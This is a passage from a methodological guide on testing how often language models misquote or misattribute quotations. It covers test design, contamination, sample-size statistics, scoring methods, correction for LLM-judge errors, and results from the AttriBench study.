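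The rates from these tasks are not comparable, even for a single model, because they have different denominators and because the tester chooses the quotations in some tasks while the model chooses them in others. A model might fail to name the speaker of most obscure quotations, yet give mostly accurate quotations when asked to supply its own, because it picks ones it knows. Averaging the tasks into one "misquotation rate" would give a number that depends mainly on how many prompts of each type the tester included.

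### Four strata of items

The set of items should have separate groups, or strata, because each answers a different question.

Testers use *documented genuine quotations* to measure how often the model gets real words right. They should draw them at random from primary records, for example by picking a random debate and then a random speech that contains a sentence clear enough to stand alone. If they start from a book of famous quotations, the model will look better than it is, because it has seen those lines most often. A longer quotation gives the model more clues to the speaker but is harder to reproduce exactly. Berman and colleagues kept quotations of 5 to 30 words and used no more than ten per author.

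*Documented misattributions* show whether the model repeats popular errors. Few exist, and most involve very famous people, so results from this stratum are weak evidence of how the model quotes ordinary politicians.

*Sentences written by the testers* show whether the model will name a speaker for words nobody has said. The correct response is that it doesn't know of a speaker. Testers should search for each sentence first, since somebody may have said it. They should also avoid publishing these sentences under real people's names, because that would add false quotations to the web.

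*Statements made after the training cutoff*, the date at which a model's training data ends, are genuine but new. With search off, the model should abstain, because a confident answer would be a guess. With search on, the same items test whether it can find and copy a recent record. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on current news, which is a useful example of how to collect such items. Politicians repeat themselves, so testers need to check that the speaker hadn't used the same line before the cutoff. Leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff also helps, because stated cutoffs are approximate.

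Within the strata, the speakers should vary in fame, profession, language and period. The number of web pages that mention a person is a rough but workable measure of fame, although it is too high for anyone who shares a name with somebody famous. These characteristics also have to vary independently, because if all the scientists are dead and all the politicians are alive, a gap between the two groups could come from either profession or period. Most records of scientists are written and most records of politicians are spoken, so including some interviews with scientists and some articles by politicians helps to separate the effect of profession from that of speech or writing. Quotations should appear in their original language.

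### When the model has already seen the test

Test items that appear in a model's training data can inflate its score, a problem called contamination. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a paper on a method for making models more truthful, reprints questions from the misquotation category of TruthfulQA, a public test. One is about who said "Only the dead have seen the end of war". The reference answer is the philosopher George Santayana, but without the method the model answered Plato. A newer model that answers Santayana may have learned this from a book or from one of the many online copies of the test.

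Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five routes and argue that keeping the test private closes only one of them, in which the items themselves enter the training data. The others work differently for quotations than for most tests:

- The model may have trained on the source documents. In a test of answering from memory this is no fault, because remembering the record is the ability in question.
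- The model's training data may extend past the event. Statements that are new to this year's models will be old to next year's, so testers have to keep replacing that stratum.
- The model may have learned the pattern of the test. If every "who said this?" question involves a misattribution, avoiding the most famous name is a winning strategy. Mixing in genuine quotations from equally famous people removes the advantage.
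- The model may find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes searches that return the exact test question or even its answer. Testers who leave search on should save the addresses of the pages the model opened and look for copies of the test among them.

Two common checks for contamination don't suit quotations. One is to reword the test items and see whether the score drops, but rewording a quotation makes it a misquotation, so testers can reword only the question around it. The other, which *Test of Time* (2025) discusses, compares scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff. A model answering from memory should do worse on new quotations even if the test wasn't in its training data, because the new speeches weren't either. A fairer check compares scores on published and unpublished items, with quotations from the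 same period and equally famous speakers. This is another reason to keep some items private, as *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends for tests of language models in general.

### Settings to record

A result describes a model under particular settings. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends keeping full logs of inputs and outputs along with the settings that produced them. For a quotation test, the record should include:

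- **Model version**: the exact identifier and the date of each run. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies update models silently, so even a named version can change.
- **Search**: on or off, and which pages the model retrieved.
- **Reasoning effort**: how much working the model may generate before it answers.
- **Temperature**: how readily the program picks less likely tokens. At zero it always takes the likeliest.
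- **System prompt**: the developer's or tester's standing instructions, including any permission to say "I don't know".
- **Access**: the consumer app, or the application programming interface (API), through which software sends prompts to a model directly.
- **Repeated runs**: how many times the model answered each prompt, and how the tester combined the answers.

The choice between app and API matters because most people use the app and most researchers use the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts through both to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine tests, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts barely changed the typical gap, and neither temperature nor reasoning settings explained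 it. The researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models.

None of the nine tests covered quotations. The closest was AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. The systems ranked almost identically on it through the app and the API (a rank correlation of 0.96). An API test may therefore show fairly well how models rank on factual recall, but it is weaker evidence of the error rate app users experience.

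The gap between API and web scores can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far chatbots validated pseudo-science. In November 2025, one version of xAI's Grok averaged 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. Three months later, the API score was 75.0, but 13 of the 15 web runs scored zero.

Companies raise the same point when they dispute a result. After Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots through APIs, Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and that using the API "isn't representative of how most people use AI". Testers therefore need to use the app itself if they want to make claims about it.

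Testers should leave the temperature where users have it and run each prompt several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to get steadier answers. A quotation that a model attributes correctly in 60% of attempts at normal temperature may come out right every time at zero, and one it attributes correctly in 40% of attempts may come out wrong every time. In one of his worked examples, the change in temperature alone raises average accuracy from 67% to 75%. Some variation also remains at zero, as NAAIMES notes, because of how providers process requests.

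### How many quotations

Suppose the tester expects an error rate $p$ and wants a 95% confidence interval that extends a margin $m$ on either side of the result. If the answers are independent, the number needed is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

The expected rate should come from a small pilot. If the pilot suggests 12%, a margin of 5 percentage points requires about 162 answers. A measured rate of 12% would then mean that the true rate is probably between 7% and 17%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points requires about 1,014 answers. If the pilot suggests 50%, the 5-point margin requires about 384 answers.

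Answers about the same speaker are not independent. A model that has read a great deal of Churchill will do well on most Churchill quotations, so the tenth one adds less information than the first. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish defined for surveys:

$$\text{design effect}=1+\rho(k-1)$$

Here $k$ is the number of quotations per speaker and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers about the same speaker. With ten quotations per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so the 5-point margin requires about 454 answers instead of 162, and the 2-point margin requires about 2,840 instead of 1,014.

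Adding speakers therefore helps more than adding quotations from the same speakers. At a correlation of 0.2, ten quotations from one person give as much information as about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more from that person can never raise this above five. The tester could reach the 5-point margin with 46 speakers and ten quotations each, or with 98 speakers and two each, which takes about 195 answers instead of about 454. The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption that should be checked in the pilot. Ignoring clustering can make the standard error much too small. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one that ignored clustering.

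Repeated runs don't count as new quotations either. If a model answers 162 prompts five times each, the tester has 162 items, not 810, and should average the five scores for each item before calculating the margin. Repetition does reduce noise, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four runs cut it by half. No number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of items from accuracy across the wider population of similar items. Enough runs can measure the first almost exactly, but they improve the estimate of the second only up to a limit, after which the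 tester needs more items.

Comparing two models takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 12% and 17%, a tester who gives each model different quotations needs about 775 per model. If both models answer the same quotations and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 391 quotations are enough, because the tester can compare the models item by item. Both figures assume independent items, so the tester has to correct them for clustering. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles clustered errors and sample-size calculations like these.

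### A small design for 40 scientists and 40 politicians

The 80 speakers come from 16 groups of five. Each group combines one profession (scientist or politician), one level of fame (famous or little known), one language (English or German) and one period (dead before 1990 or active today). German is only an example, and any language that the graders read well would do. The design covers all five tasks:

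| Task | Items | Prompts | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speaker | 320 genuine quotations (4 per speaker), 80 misattributions, 80 tester-written sentences, 80 post-cutoff statements | 560 | 3 |
| Supply a quotation | 4 topics per speaker | 320 | 1 |
| Respond to a wrong credit | 2 genuine quotations per speaker, each shown with the right and a wrong name | 320 | 3 |
| Write an article | 1 per speaker | 80 | 1 |
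| Summarise a supplied text | 1 per speaker | 80 | 1 |

The post-cutoff statements come from the 40 active speakers, two from each. The misattributions involve the 40 famous speakers, at most four per person, and most will probably concern people who are dead. For the wrong credits, the false name comes from the same group of five, so the model can't reject it merely because the person lived in the wrong century. The texts to summarise are debates, hearings and interviews with at least two speakers, or exchanges of letters for the older scientists.

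Testers settle the wording of the prompts using a few speakers outside the 80, check that the logs are complete, and then make no further changes to the prompts. They run every task with search off, then repeat all but the summaries with search on, for a total of 6,160 answers per model. Most answers need only a comparison with the answer key, so those tasks can have three runs. The supplied quotations and those in the articles take far more work to check because each may need its own search of the records.

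With four quotations per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.6, so a margin of error of 5 percentage points at a 12% error rate requires about 260 answers. The 320 prompts for supplied quotations allow for 60 abstentions. If the model abstains more than 60 times, the margin widens, and the tester should report the abstention rate next to the error rate.

In the naming task, the 320 genuine quotations give a margin of error of about 4.5 points at an error rate of 12%, or 6.9 points at 50%. At 12%, the margin is 6.4 points for either profession alone and 9 points for the difference between them. The design can detect a large gap between scientists and politicians but will probably miss a small one. These margins are slightly too narrow, because the usual methods for clustered data need roughly 50 clusters, according to *GYROval*, and each profession has only 40 speakers.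 The groups of five balance the sample but are far too small to report separately.

When the testers publish their results, they release the prompts, settings and logs for 16 speakers, one from each group, so that others can inspect the method. They keep the material for the other 64 private so they can test later models with it, and replace the post-cutoff statements each time.

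## Scoring the answers

The design for 80 speakers produces far more quotations than people can check by hand, so software compares each one with the records and passes the doubtful ones to human judges. The procedure has six steps:

1. Extract every passage in quotation marks, with the credited speaker and the sentence around it. If there is none, note whether the model abstained or only paraphrased.
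2. Normalise the quotation and the records, so that differences in typography don't count as differences in wording.
3. Search the credited speaker's records first, then everybody else's.
4. Align the quotation with the closest passage word by word and list the differences.
5. Label the quotation genuine, altered, misattributed, apocryphal or not found.
6. Send unclear cases to two human judges who don't know which model wrote the answer. These include quotations with different wording from the record, fragments of longer sentences, and quotations the search didn't find.

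A quotation can be both altered and misattributed. Testers should record both labels but count the quotation once, as misattributed, so that the category counts add up to the total.

### Extraction, normalisation and search

Writers also put quotation marks around titles and around words they mean ironically. For *DirectQuote*, Zhang and Liu (2021) collected 10,279 direct quotations from news articles. They had software extract everything inside quotation marks, then had people pick out the real quotations. About 15% had no identifiable speaker, as when a remark is credited to "many". A language model being tested can fabricate such a quotation but not misattribute it. Zhang and Liu kept only quotations containing a complete clause. This simplifies the work but would exclude "stupid trade war", the phrase ChatGPT wrongly attributed to Trudeau, so testers should keep short phrases too.

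Normalisation can change the results a great deal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer medical questions and support each claim with a verbatim quotation from clinical guidelines. Their software normalises the text by converting it to lower case, ignoring differences in the style of quotation marks and dashes, and collapsing extra spaces. Of the quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, 44.8% matched the source character for character, and another 23.9% matched only after normalisation.

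Ignoring punctuation can remove the difference between two models. In *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), 46.9% of GPT-5.4's quotations from parents were verbatim, against 40.6% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Ignoring punctuation raised both scores to 59.4%. The test used only ten transcripts, so the original gap may have been noise. Testers should keep the raw text as well, because converting it to lower case also hides real differences, such as the one between "labour" and the Labour Party.

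*QUOTUS* (Niculae, Suen and colleagues, 2015) offers a good search method to adapt. It matched quotations in news articles to transcripts of 2,274 speeches by Barack Obama. It ignored quotations of fewer than six words, to avoid accidental matches, and searched only speeches from the seven days before each article. That time limit won't work for a language model, which can quote from any year, but a tester can start with the date the model gives. For quotations under six words, the tester can limit the search to the credited speaker's records and have a human check the result.

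The records used to check a quotation matter as much as the search. *QUILL* looks up each quotation in its own database before trying search engines, and the English part of that database comes from the aggregators BrainyQuote, A-Z Quotes and Goodreads. Annotators approved 99 of 100 English entries, but they checked them with search engines, which may return copies of the same errors. A model that repeats a popular misattribution could therefore pass *QUILL*'s authenticity test.

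### Three ways to compare wording

Suppose a politician's speech contains this 15-word sentence, invented for this example: "We will not, as I told the committee in March, raise taxes on working families."

*Exact matching* tests whether the quoted words appear in the record as one unbroken run. After normalisation, an answer that gives all 15 words but omits the commas still matches, but one that has "increase" instead of "raise" does not.

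*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Testers can count characters or, as here, words. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ words of the quotation and the first $j$ words of the record. Then

$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words at those positions are the same and 1 if they differ. The first option covers a word found only in the quotation, the second a word found only in the record, and the third a match or a replacement. The computation starts from $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$ and fills in the rest. If an answer has "increase" instead of "raise", the distance is 1. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting from 1 gives a similarity of 93%.

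A simpler measure, Hamming distance, compares the texts position by position. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains that Hamming distance can't realign the texts after an insertion or deletion. One missing word near the start would make almost every later word count as a mismatch.

*N-gram overlap* counts how many runs of $n$ consecutive words in the quotation also occur in the record. With $n=3$, a 15-word sentence contains 13 runs. Replacing "raise" breaks the three runs that include it, leaving 10 of 13, or 77%. This method is fast because software can index the runs in advance. *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (2026), a study of biblical allusions in fiction, checked quotations by searching the King James Bible for four-word fragments. A matching fragment locates a passage, but the rest of the quotation may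 still be wrong.

The table compares five versions with the whole sentence.

| Version in the answer | Exact match | Edit distance in words | Similarity | Three-word runs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 words, no commas | Yes | 0 | 100% | 13 of 13 |
| "increase" for "raise" | No | 1 | 93% | 10 of 13 |
| "not" missing | No | 1 | 93% | 10 of 12 |
| "We will not … raise taxes on working families" | No | 7 | 53% | 4 of 6 |
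| Faithful German translation (17 words) | No | 17 | 0% | 0 of 15 |

Dropping "not" reverses the promise, yet it has the same edit distance as swapping in a harmless synonym and a higher n-gram overlap (83% against 77%). The ellipsis removes only an aside but counts as seven edits. The translation shares no words with the English.

No threshold can separate the fair versions in this table from the unfair ones. *ChemQuests* (2025), a database of questions and answers drawn from chemistry papers, accepted passages that were at least 80% similar to the source. That cut-off would accept the version missing "not" and reject the one with a fair ellipsis. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which checks quotations from research papers, is more lenient, with a cut-off of 0.6 on its own confidence score. Such thresholds work for finding the passage a quotation came from. To classify the quotation, somebody has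 to look at the words that differ, especially negations, numbers, names and words such as "may" and "must".

Testers also need to check what the software rejects. The ChemQuests team reviewed 10% of the pairs that passed and estimated that over 95% were accurate, but this doesn't measure how many of the 598 discarded pairs were good.

Exact matching can accept a quotation that misrepresents the speaker. An answer claiming that the politician promised to "raise taxes on working families" would pass because those words appear consecutively in the speech, even though the politician made no such promise.

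### Rules for edited quotations

Journalists disagree about how much editing a quotation can take. Associated Press' *Telling the Story* forbids altering quotations even to correct grammar. Online News Association's *Quotations* prefers unedited quotations but allows changes that help the audience understand, provided the meaning stays the same. The stricter standard is the better default for a test, because readers take quotation marks to promise exact words. House style is a separate matter. According to Poynter (2026), Associated Press style rules out brackets and ellipses at the start or end of a quotation, but a model that uses them is at least telling readers about the edit. The following rules are one workable set:

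| Feature | Rule |
|---|---|
| Ellipsis | Accept it if the fragments come from one passage, in order, and the missing words don't change the meaning |
| Unmarked omission | Altered, except for fillers such as "um" |
| Brackets | Skip the bracketed words when matching, then check that they fairly explain or replace the original |
| Tense change | Accept it in brackets, as in "[was]"; otherwise altered |
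| Speaker's name | Accept any form that identifies the right person |
| Partial quotation | Match only the quoted words, but judge them with the sentence around them |
| Translation | Have someone who reads both languages compare it with the original |

Software can handle part of the ellipsis rule by splitting the quotation at the dots and matching each fragment separately. *RELIC* (2022), a dataset of literary criticism, uses a related method called longest common subsequence, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. This method found a sentence from Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* that ordinary approximate matching had missed because the critic had replaced the sentence's opening with an ellipsis.

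Zhang, Chen and colleagues accept a quotation with an ellipsis if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appear in the source in the right order. This rule would also accept "This government will … raise taxes" from a speech containing "This government will not raise taxes", so a human has to read the omitted words. One useful test, from the Government of Canada's writing guide *quotations omissions*, is whether the omitted phrase limits the noun before it. Cutting "who met on Tuesday" from "Ministers, who met on Tuesday, rejected the plan" only removes a detail. If the original has no commas, the same cut changes the meaning, because the sentence was only about the ministers who met on Tuesday and now seems to be about all ministers.

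Unmarked omissions are more serious because readers can't see them. *Are Quotes Sacred?* (Germer, 1995) describes how the Denver Post quoted Richard Lamm, a former governor of Colorado, as saying "You got a duty to die and get out of the way." An editor had removed an ellipsis, and the reporter had guessed at a word he couldn't quite hear. The Associated Press picked up the quotation, and a New York tabloid ran it under the headline "Aged Are Told to Drop Dead".

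A partial quotation can mislead even when every word in it is accurate. In an example from the Online News Association, a president says "I will go to war … but only if necessary" and a reporter quotes only "I will go to war". The tester should label such a quotation "altered" even though it passes an exact-match check.

To score names, Berman and colleagues compared each answer with the author's name and known aliases, ignoring capital letters. This method accepts either "Mark Twain" or "Samuel Clemens", but "William Pitt" could mean either of two prime ministers, father and son. Zhang and Liu link each speaker to an entry in Wikidata, a public database of people and things, which avoids the problem if the answer gives enough context to choose the right entry.

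Human judges need training to apply such rules consistently. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, had two journalism students decide whether quotations in Korean headlines kept the meaning of the quotations in the article below. After eight training rounds over two weeks, the students reached an agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Of the 1,600 headline quotations whose wording differed from the article's, 814 (51%) changed the meaning. The researchers' best model, small by today's standards, often confused quotations that changed the meaning with those that kept it. It wrongly flagged some headlines that joined two separate statements into one quotation. Under the rules above, a quotation joined from different parts of a speech counts as altered, even if both halves are accurate.

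### What to divide by

Each type of error needs its own rate. The *fabrication rate*, *alteration rate* and *misattribution rate* are the shares of quotations labeled fabricated, altered and misattributed. The *abstention rate* is the share of requests for which the model declined to give a quotation. When the task is to identify who said a given quotation, the equivalent figures are the shares of answers that name the right person, a wrong person or nobody.

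Suppose a tester sends a model 500 requests for quotations. The model abstains 80 times and paraphrases without quoting 20 times. The other 400 answers contain 800 quotations, of which 52 are fabricated, 32 altered and 12 misattributed. The tester has traced all 800 quotations, and none is apocryphal. The 96 false quotations appear in 70 answers.

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
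| Requests that led to at least one false quotation | 70 / 500 | 14% |
| Answers with quotations in which at least one is false | 70 / 400 | 17.5% |
| Quotations that are false | 96 / 800 | 12% |

All three figures are correct. The first measures the risk to a user who asks for a quotation, the second measures the risk to a reader who sees an answer containing quotations, and the third measures the reliability of a single quotation. The third is the sum of a fabrication rate of 6.5%, an alteration rate of 4% and a misattribution rate of 1.5%. The abstention rate is 16%.

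The error rate per request falls when a model abstains more, even if its quotations are no more accurate. If the model gave quotations in only 200 answers and 35 of these contained an error, the rate per request would drop from 14% to 7%, while the rate per answer with quotations would stay at 17.5%. The abstention rate therefore belongs next to the error rates. Whether to penalise wrong guesses more than abstentions is a separate choice. Some quotations will remain untraced and keep the label "not found".

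Published results depend on the denominator in the same way. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations fully supported 44.1% of the claims that came with a verbatim quotation, but 24.9% of all its claims.

Reporting an error rate alongside accuracy adds little if the model hardly ever abstains. In *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025) asked three older models who wrote various book passages, and reported both accuracy and a "hallucination" index. The best model scored 0.724 for accuracy and 0.263 on the index. These add up to almost 1, which suggests that the model rarely abstained.

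### Checking a model that acts as judge

Testers often give the unclear cases to another language model, called a judge, because human labeling is slow and expensive. They also need to test the judge, for example by having people label a sample of the same quotations without seeing the judge's labels, then comparing the two sets.

Simple agreement is a poor measure because most quotations are correct. In the example above, a judge that approved everything would agree with the humans on 88% of quotations. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

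$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. The judge that approves everything gets a kappa of 0.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues had two people label 70 cases without seeing the judge's labels. The judge agreed with each person (kappa of 0.858 and 0.810) about as well as the two agreed with each other (0.853). But both annotators had co-written the paper, and 70 cases is a small sample. Berman and colleagues report 99% accuracy for their name-matching software, but they checked it with a second model, so the figure measures only how often two programs agreed.

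The tester also needs the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of false quotations it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of correct quotations it approves, because kappa doesn't show which way the judge errs. A judge can have high sensitivity and still flag many correct quotations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted errors into excerpts from legal briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of its flags that were right, was only 55.0%, which implies that only about 41% of its flags were right.

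How the tester picks the sample also affects the measured sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 96 of 800 quotations, and people label 50 flagged and 50 approved ones. They find that 39 of the flagged quotations are false, but only 1 of the approved ones. Within the sample, the judge caught 39 of 40 false quotations, a sensitivity of 97.5%. But the approved group is much larger than the flagged group. If the sample's error rates hold for all 800 quotations, the judge caught about 75 false ones among the 96 it flagged and missed about 14 among the 704 it approved, so its real sensitivity is about 84%.

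### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let $p$ be the share of quotations the judge flags, $\pi$ the true share of false quotations, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the false quotations and, wrongly, a share $1-Sp$ of the correct ones:

$$p=Se\,\pi+(1-Sp)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 12% of quotations, the true rate of false quotations is $(0.12+0.97-1)/(0.90+0.97-1)=0.09/0.87$, or about 10.3%. Out of 800 quotations, the judge would have caught about 75 of the 83 false ones and wrongly flagged about 21 correct ones.

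With this judge, the uncorrected figure overstates true rates below about 23%, where false alarms outnumber missed errors, and understates higher ones. For example, a true rate of 40% would appear as 37.8%.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected rate less certain. For $n$ quotations, with human labels for $m_1$ false and $m_0$ correct ones, Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

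$$\mathrm{Var}(\pi)=\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\pi)^2\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+\pi^2\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

With 800 independent quotations and 100 labels each for correct and false quotations, the 95% margin around 10.3% is about 4.4 percentage points. It would be 2.6 points if the judge's accuracy were known exactly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, because most quotations are correct. Labeling 170 correct and 30 false quotations instead would narrow the margin to 3.9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten labels of each kind to choose the split.

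The correction gives a negative rate if the judge flags fewer quotations than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used a judge with a specificity of 0.968, sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. The correction also becomes unstable with a weak judge, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6, the correction divides by 0.2, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes five points in the corrected one.

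The formula also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on the labelled sample and on the full test. This may well be false when a tester reuses one model's labelled sample for another. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations in the legal briefs but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, so its overall sensitivity depended on the mix of errors. Similarly, a judge that easily spots invented quotations may miss subtle alterations, and it would then be less sensitive on a model that mostly alters real quotations. Testers should therefore label a sample from each model they compare.

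### When the test finds no errors

A model that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have a true error rate near 1%. If the rate is $\pi$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-\pi)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

$$\pi=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.00994$$

The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, but clustering raises it. With the design effect of 1.6 for four quotations per speaker, 300 quotations carry as much information as about 188 independent ones, so the bound is about 1.6% instead of 1%.

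The calculation also assumes that the scorer catches every error. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service-style transaction agents that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge is uninformative. If a judge of quotations caught only 20% of errors, zero flags in 300 trials would be compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. Even if all 300 quotations were correct, a judge with a specificity of 0.97 should wrongly flag about nine of them, so if it flags none, it is probably not performing as it did on the labelled sample.

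### Weighting errors by meaning

An unweighted error rate counts a missing "not" the same as a harmless synonym. Researchers who check citations in scientific papers separate major errors from minor ones, a division that *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) traces to 1987. In that field, though, "quotation error" means any statement that misreports its source, with or without quotation marks. Later schemes added finer grades, but their categories often overlap.

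In the example of 800 quotations, suppose 8 of the 32 altered quotations changed the speaker's meaning. If each of the other 24 counts as a quarter of an error, the total falls from 96 errors to 78 and the error rate from 12% to 9.8%. The lower rate may describe the harm better. For example, one misquotation that Liu and colleagues created changes "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", which would mislead few readers about the argument.

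But the data don't justify a weight of a quarter over any other, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose that, in the same number of quotations, one model makes 10 errors that change the meaning and 40 that don't, while another makes 20 errors, all of which change the meaning. If an error that doesn't change the meaning counts as 0.1, the first model scores 14 and the second scores 20, so the first looks better. If it counts as 0.5, the first model's score rises to 30 and it looks worse.

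Weighting errors also makes a fabricated quotation look less serious when it is plausible, like the words a website invented for Reuben Binns. Judges scoring the answers are more likely to disagree about meaning than about wording, and courts have their own test of whether a misquotation changes the meaning. Testers should therefore publish the unweighted rate first, then the weighted rate with its weights and the number of errors at each level, so that readers can apply different weights.

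## How often models misquote from memory

AttriBench, the largest recent test of quoting from memory, gives a model a quotation and checks whether it names the right author. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, was right about a quarter of the time and named the wrong person about 60% of the time. Most of the quotations in the test are obscure, so these rates would greatly overstate the errors on a famous line by Lincoln. The test also doesn't measure how often models invent quotations, because it supplies the words. The main evidence on invention dates from 2024, when about a fifth of the quotations GPT-4o supplied were not genuine.

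### Naming the author of a short quotation

Berman and colleagues built AttriBench, published in April 2026, from JSTET, a corpus of 500,000 quotations from a 2018 project on suggesting quotations for images. They removed bands, companies and other authors that are not individuals, deleted bylines left in the quoted text, and dropped any quotation that the corpus listed under more than one author. A check of 200 of the remaining quotations found two wrong attributions, so errors in the answer key explain very little of the models' poor results. But dropping quotations with several listed authors probably also removed many of the lines that people most often misattribute, so AttriBench tests models on ordinary quotations rather than popular misattributions.

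Berman and colleagues wanted to know whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. That comparison is fair only if the groups are equally famous, and in JSTET they were not. The researchers measured fame by the number of Google results for an author's name, and the typical White man had about three times as many as the typical Black woman. JSTET's authors were also 82% White and 64% male. The researchers left out anyone with fewer than 1,000 results and matched each author in the smallest group with one from each of the other groups who had a similar number of results. They then drew the same number of quotations from all four people. They repeated the matching 100 times, with the authors in a different random order each time, and kept the version with the best combination of size and balance.

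The researchers built two sets this way. The race-and-gender set has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 Black and White men and women. The four-race set has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 Asian, Black, Latino and White authors. The typical author has roughly 107,000 Google results in the first set and 126,000 in the second. Google counts are a crude measure, so they also counted how often each name appears in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The two counts agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.77.

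The researchers tested eleven models without search, including GPT-5.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Each model answered every prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever they could and set it to "low" for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The direct prompt was "Please identify the author of the following quote." In a system prompt, the researchers told the model to be concise and factual and to answer in one sentence at most. They didn't tell the model in either prompt that it could say it didn't know.

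GPT-5.1 named the right author most often, for 26.7% of the quotations in the race-and-gender set and 22.6% in the four-race set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored one or two percentage points lower, and Kimi K2.5 scored 22.5% and 18.5%. At least six of the eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored below 10% on both sets, and GPT-OSS-120B scored below 2%. With almost 8,000 quotations, the statistical margin on GPT-5.1's score is only about one percentage point, even after allowing for several quotations per author. Choosing different quotations or settings could change the score by much more.

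When a model fails to name the right author, it may have named somebody else or nobody. Berman and colleagues don't report how often models named the wrong person, but their other figures let us calculate it. Under the direct prompt, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 8.9% of the quotations by White men, 11.2% of those by White women, 15.8% of those by Black men and 16.0% of those by Black women. The four groups are the same size, so it named nobody for 13.0% overall. It named the right author for 26.7%, which leaves $100-26.7-13.0=60.3\%$ for which it named a wrong person. The same calculation for the four-race set gives 61.2%.

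Readers may find it more useful to know how often the model is right when it gives a name. GPT-5.1 named somebody for 87% of the quotations in the race-and-gender set and was right in 31% of those cases. So a user who asked it about an unfamiliar quotation of this kind, with search off, should have expected the name to be wrong. The instructions may have made this worse, since they called for a short factual answer and included nothing about abstaining.

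### When the question is not about the author

Berman and colleagues also tried an indirect prompt: "Briefly summarize the context in which the following quote was written." The model can answer this without naming anyone. The table shows the results for two models on the race-and-gender set. The right-author figures come from the paper, the no-name figures are averages of its group results, and the other two columns are calculated from these.

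| Model and prompt | Right author | Wrong person | No name | Right when it gave a name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
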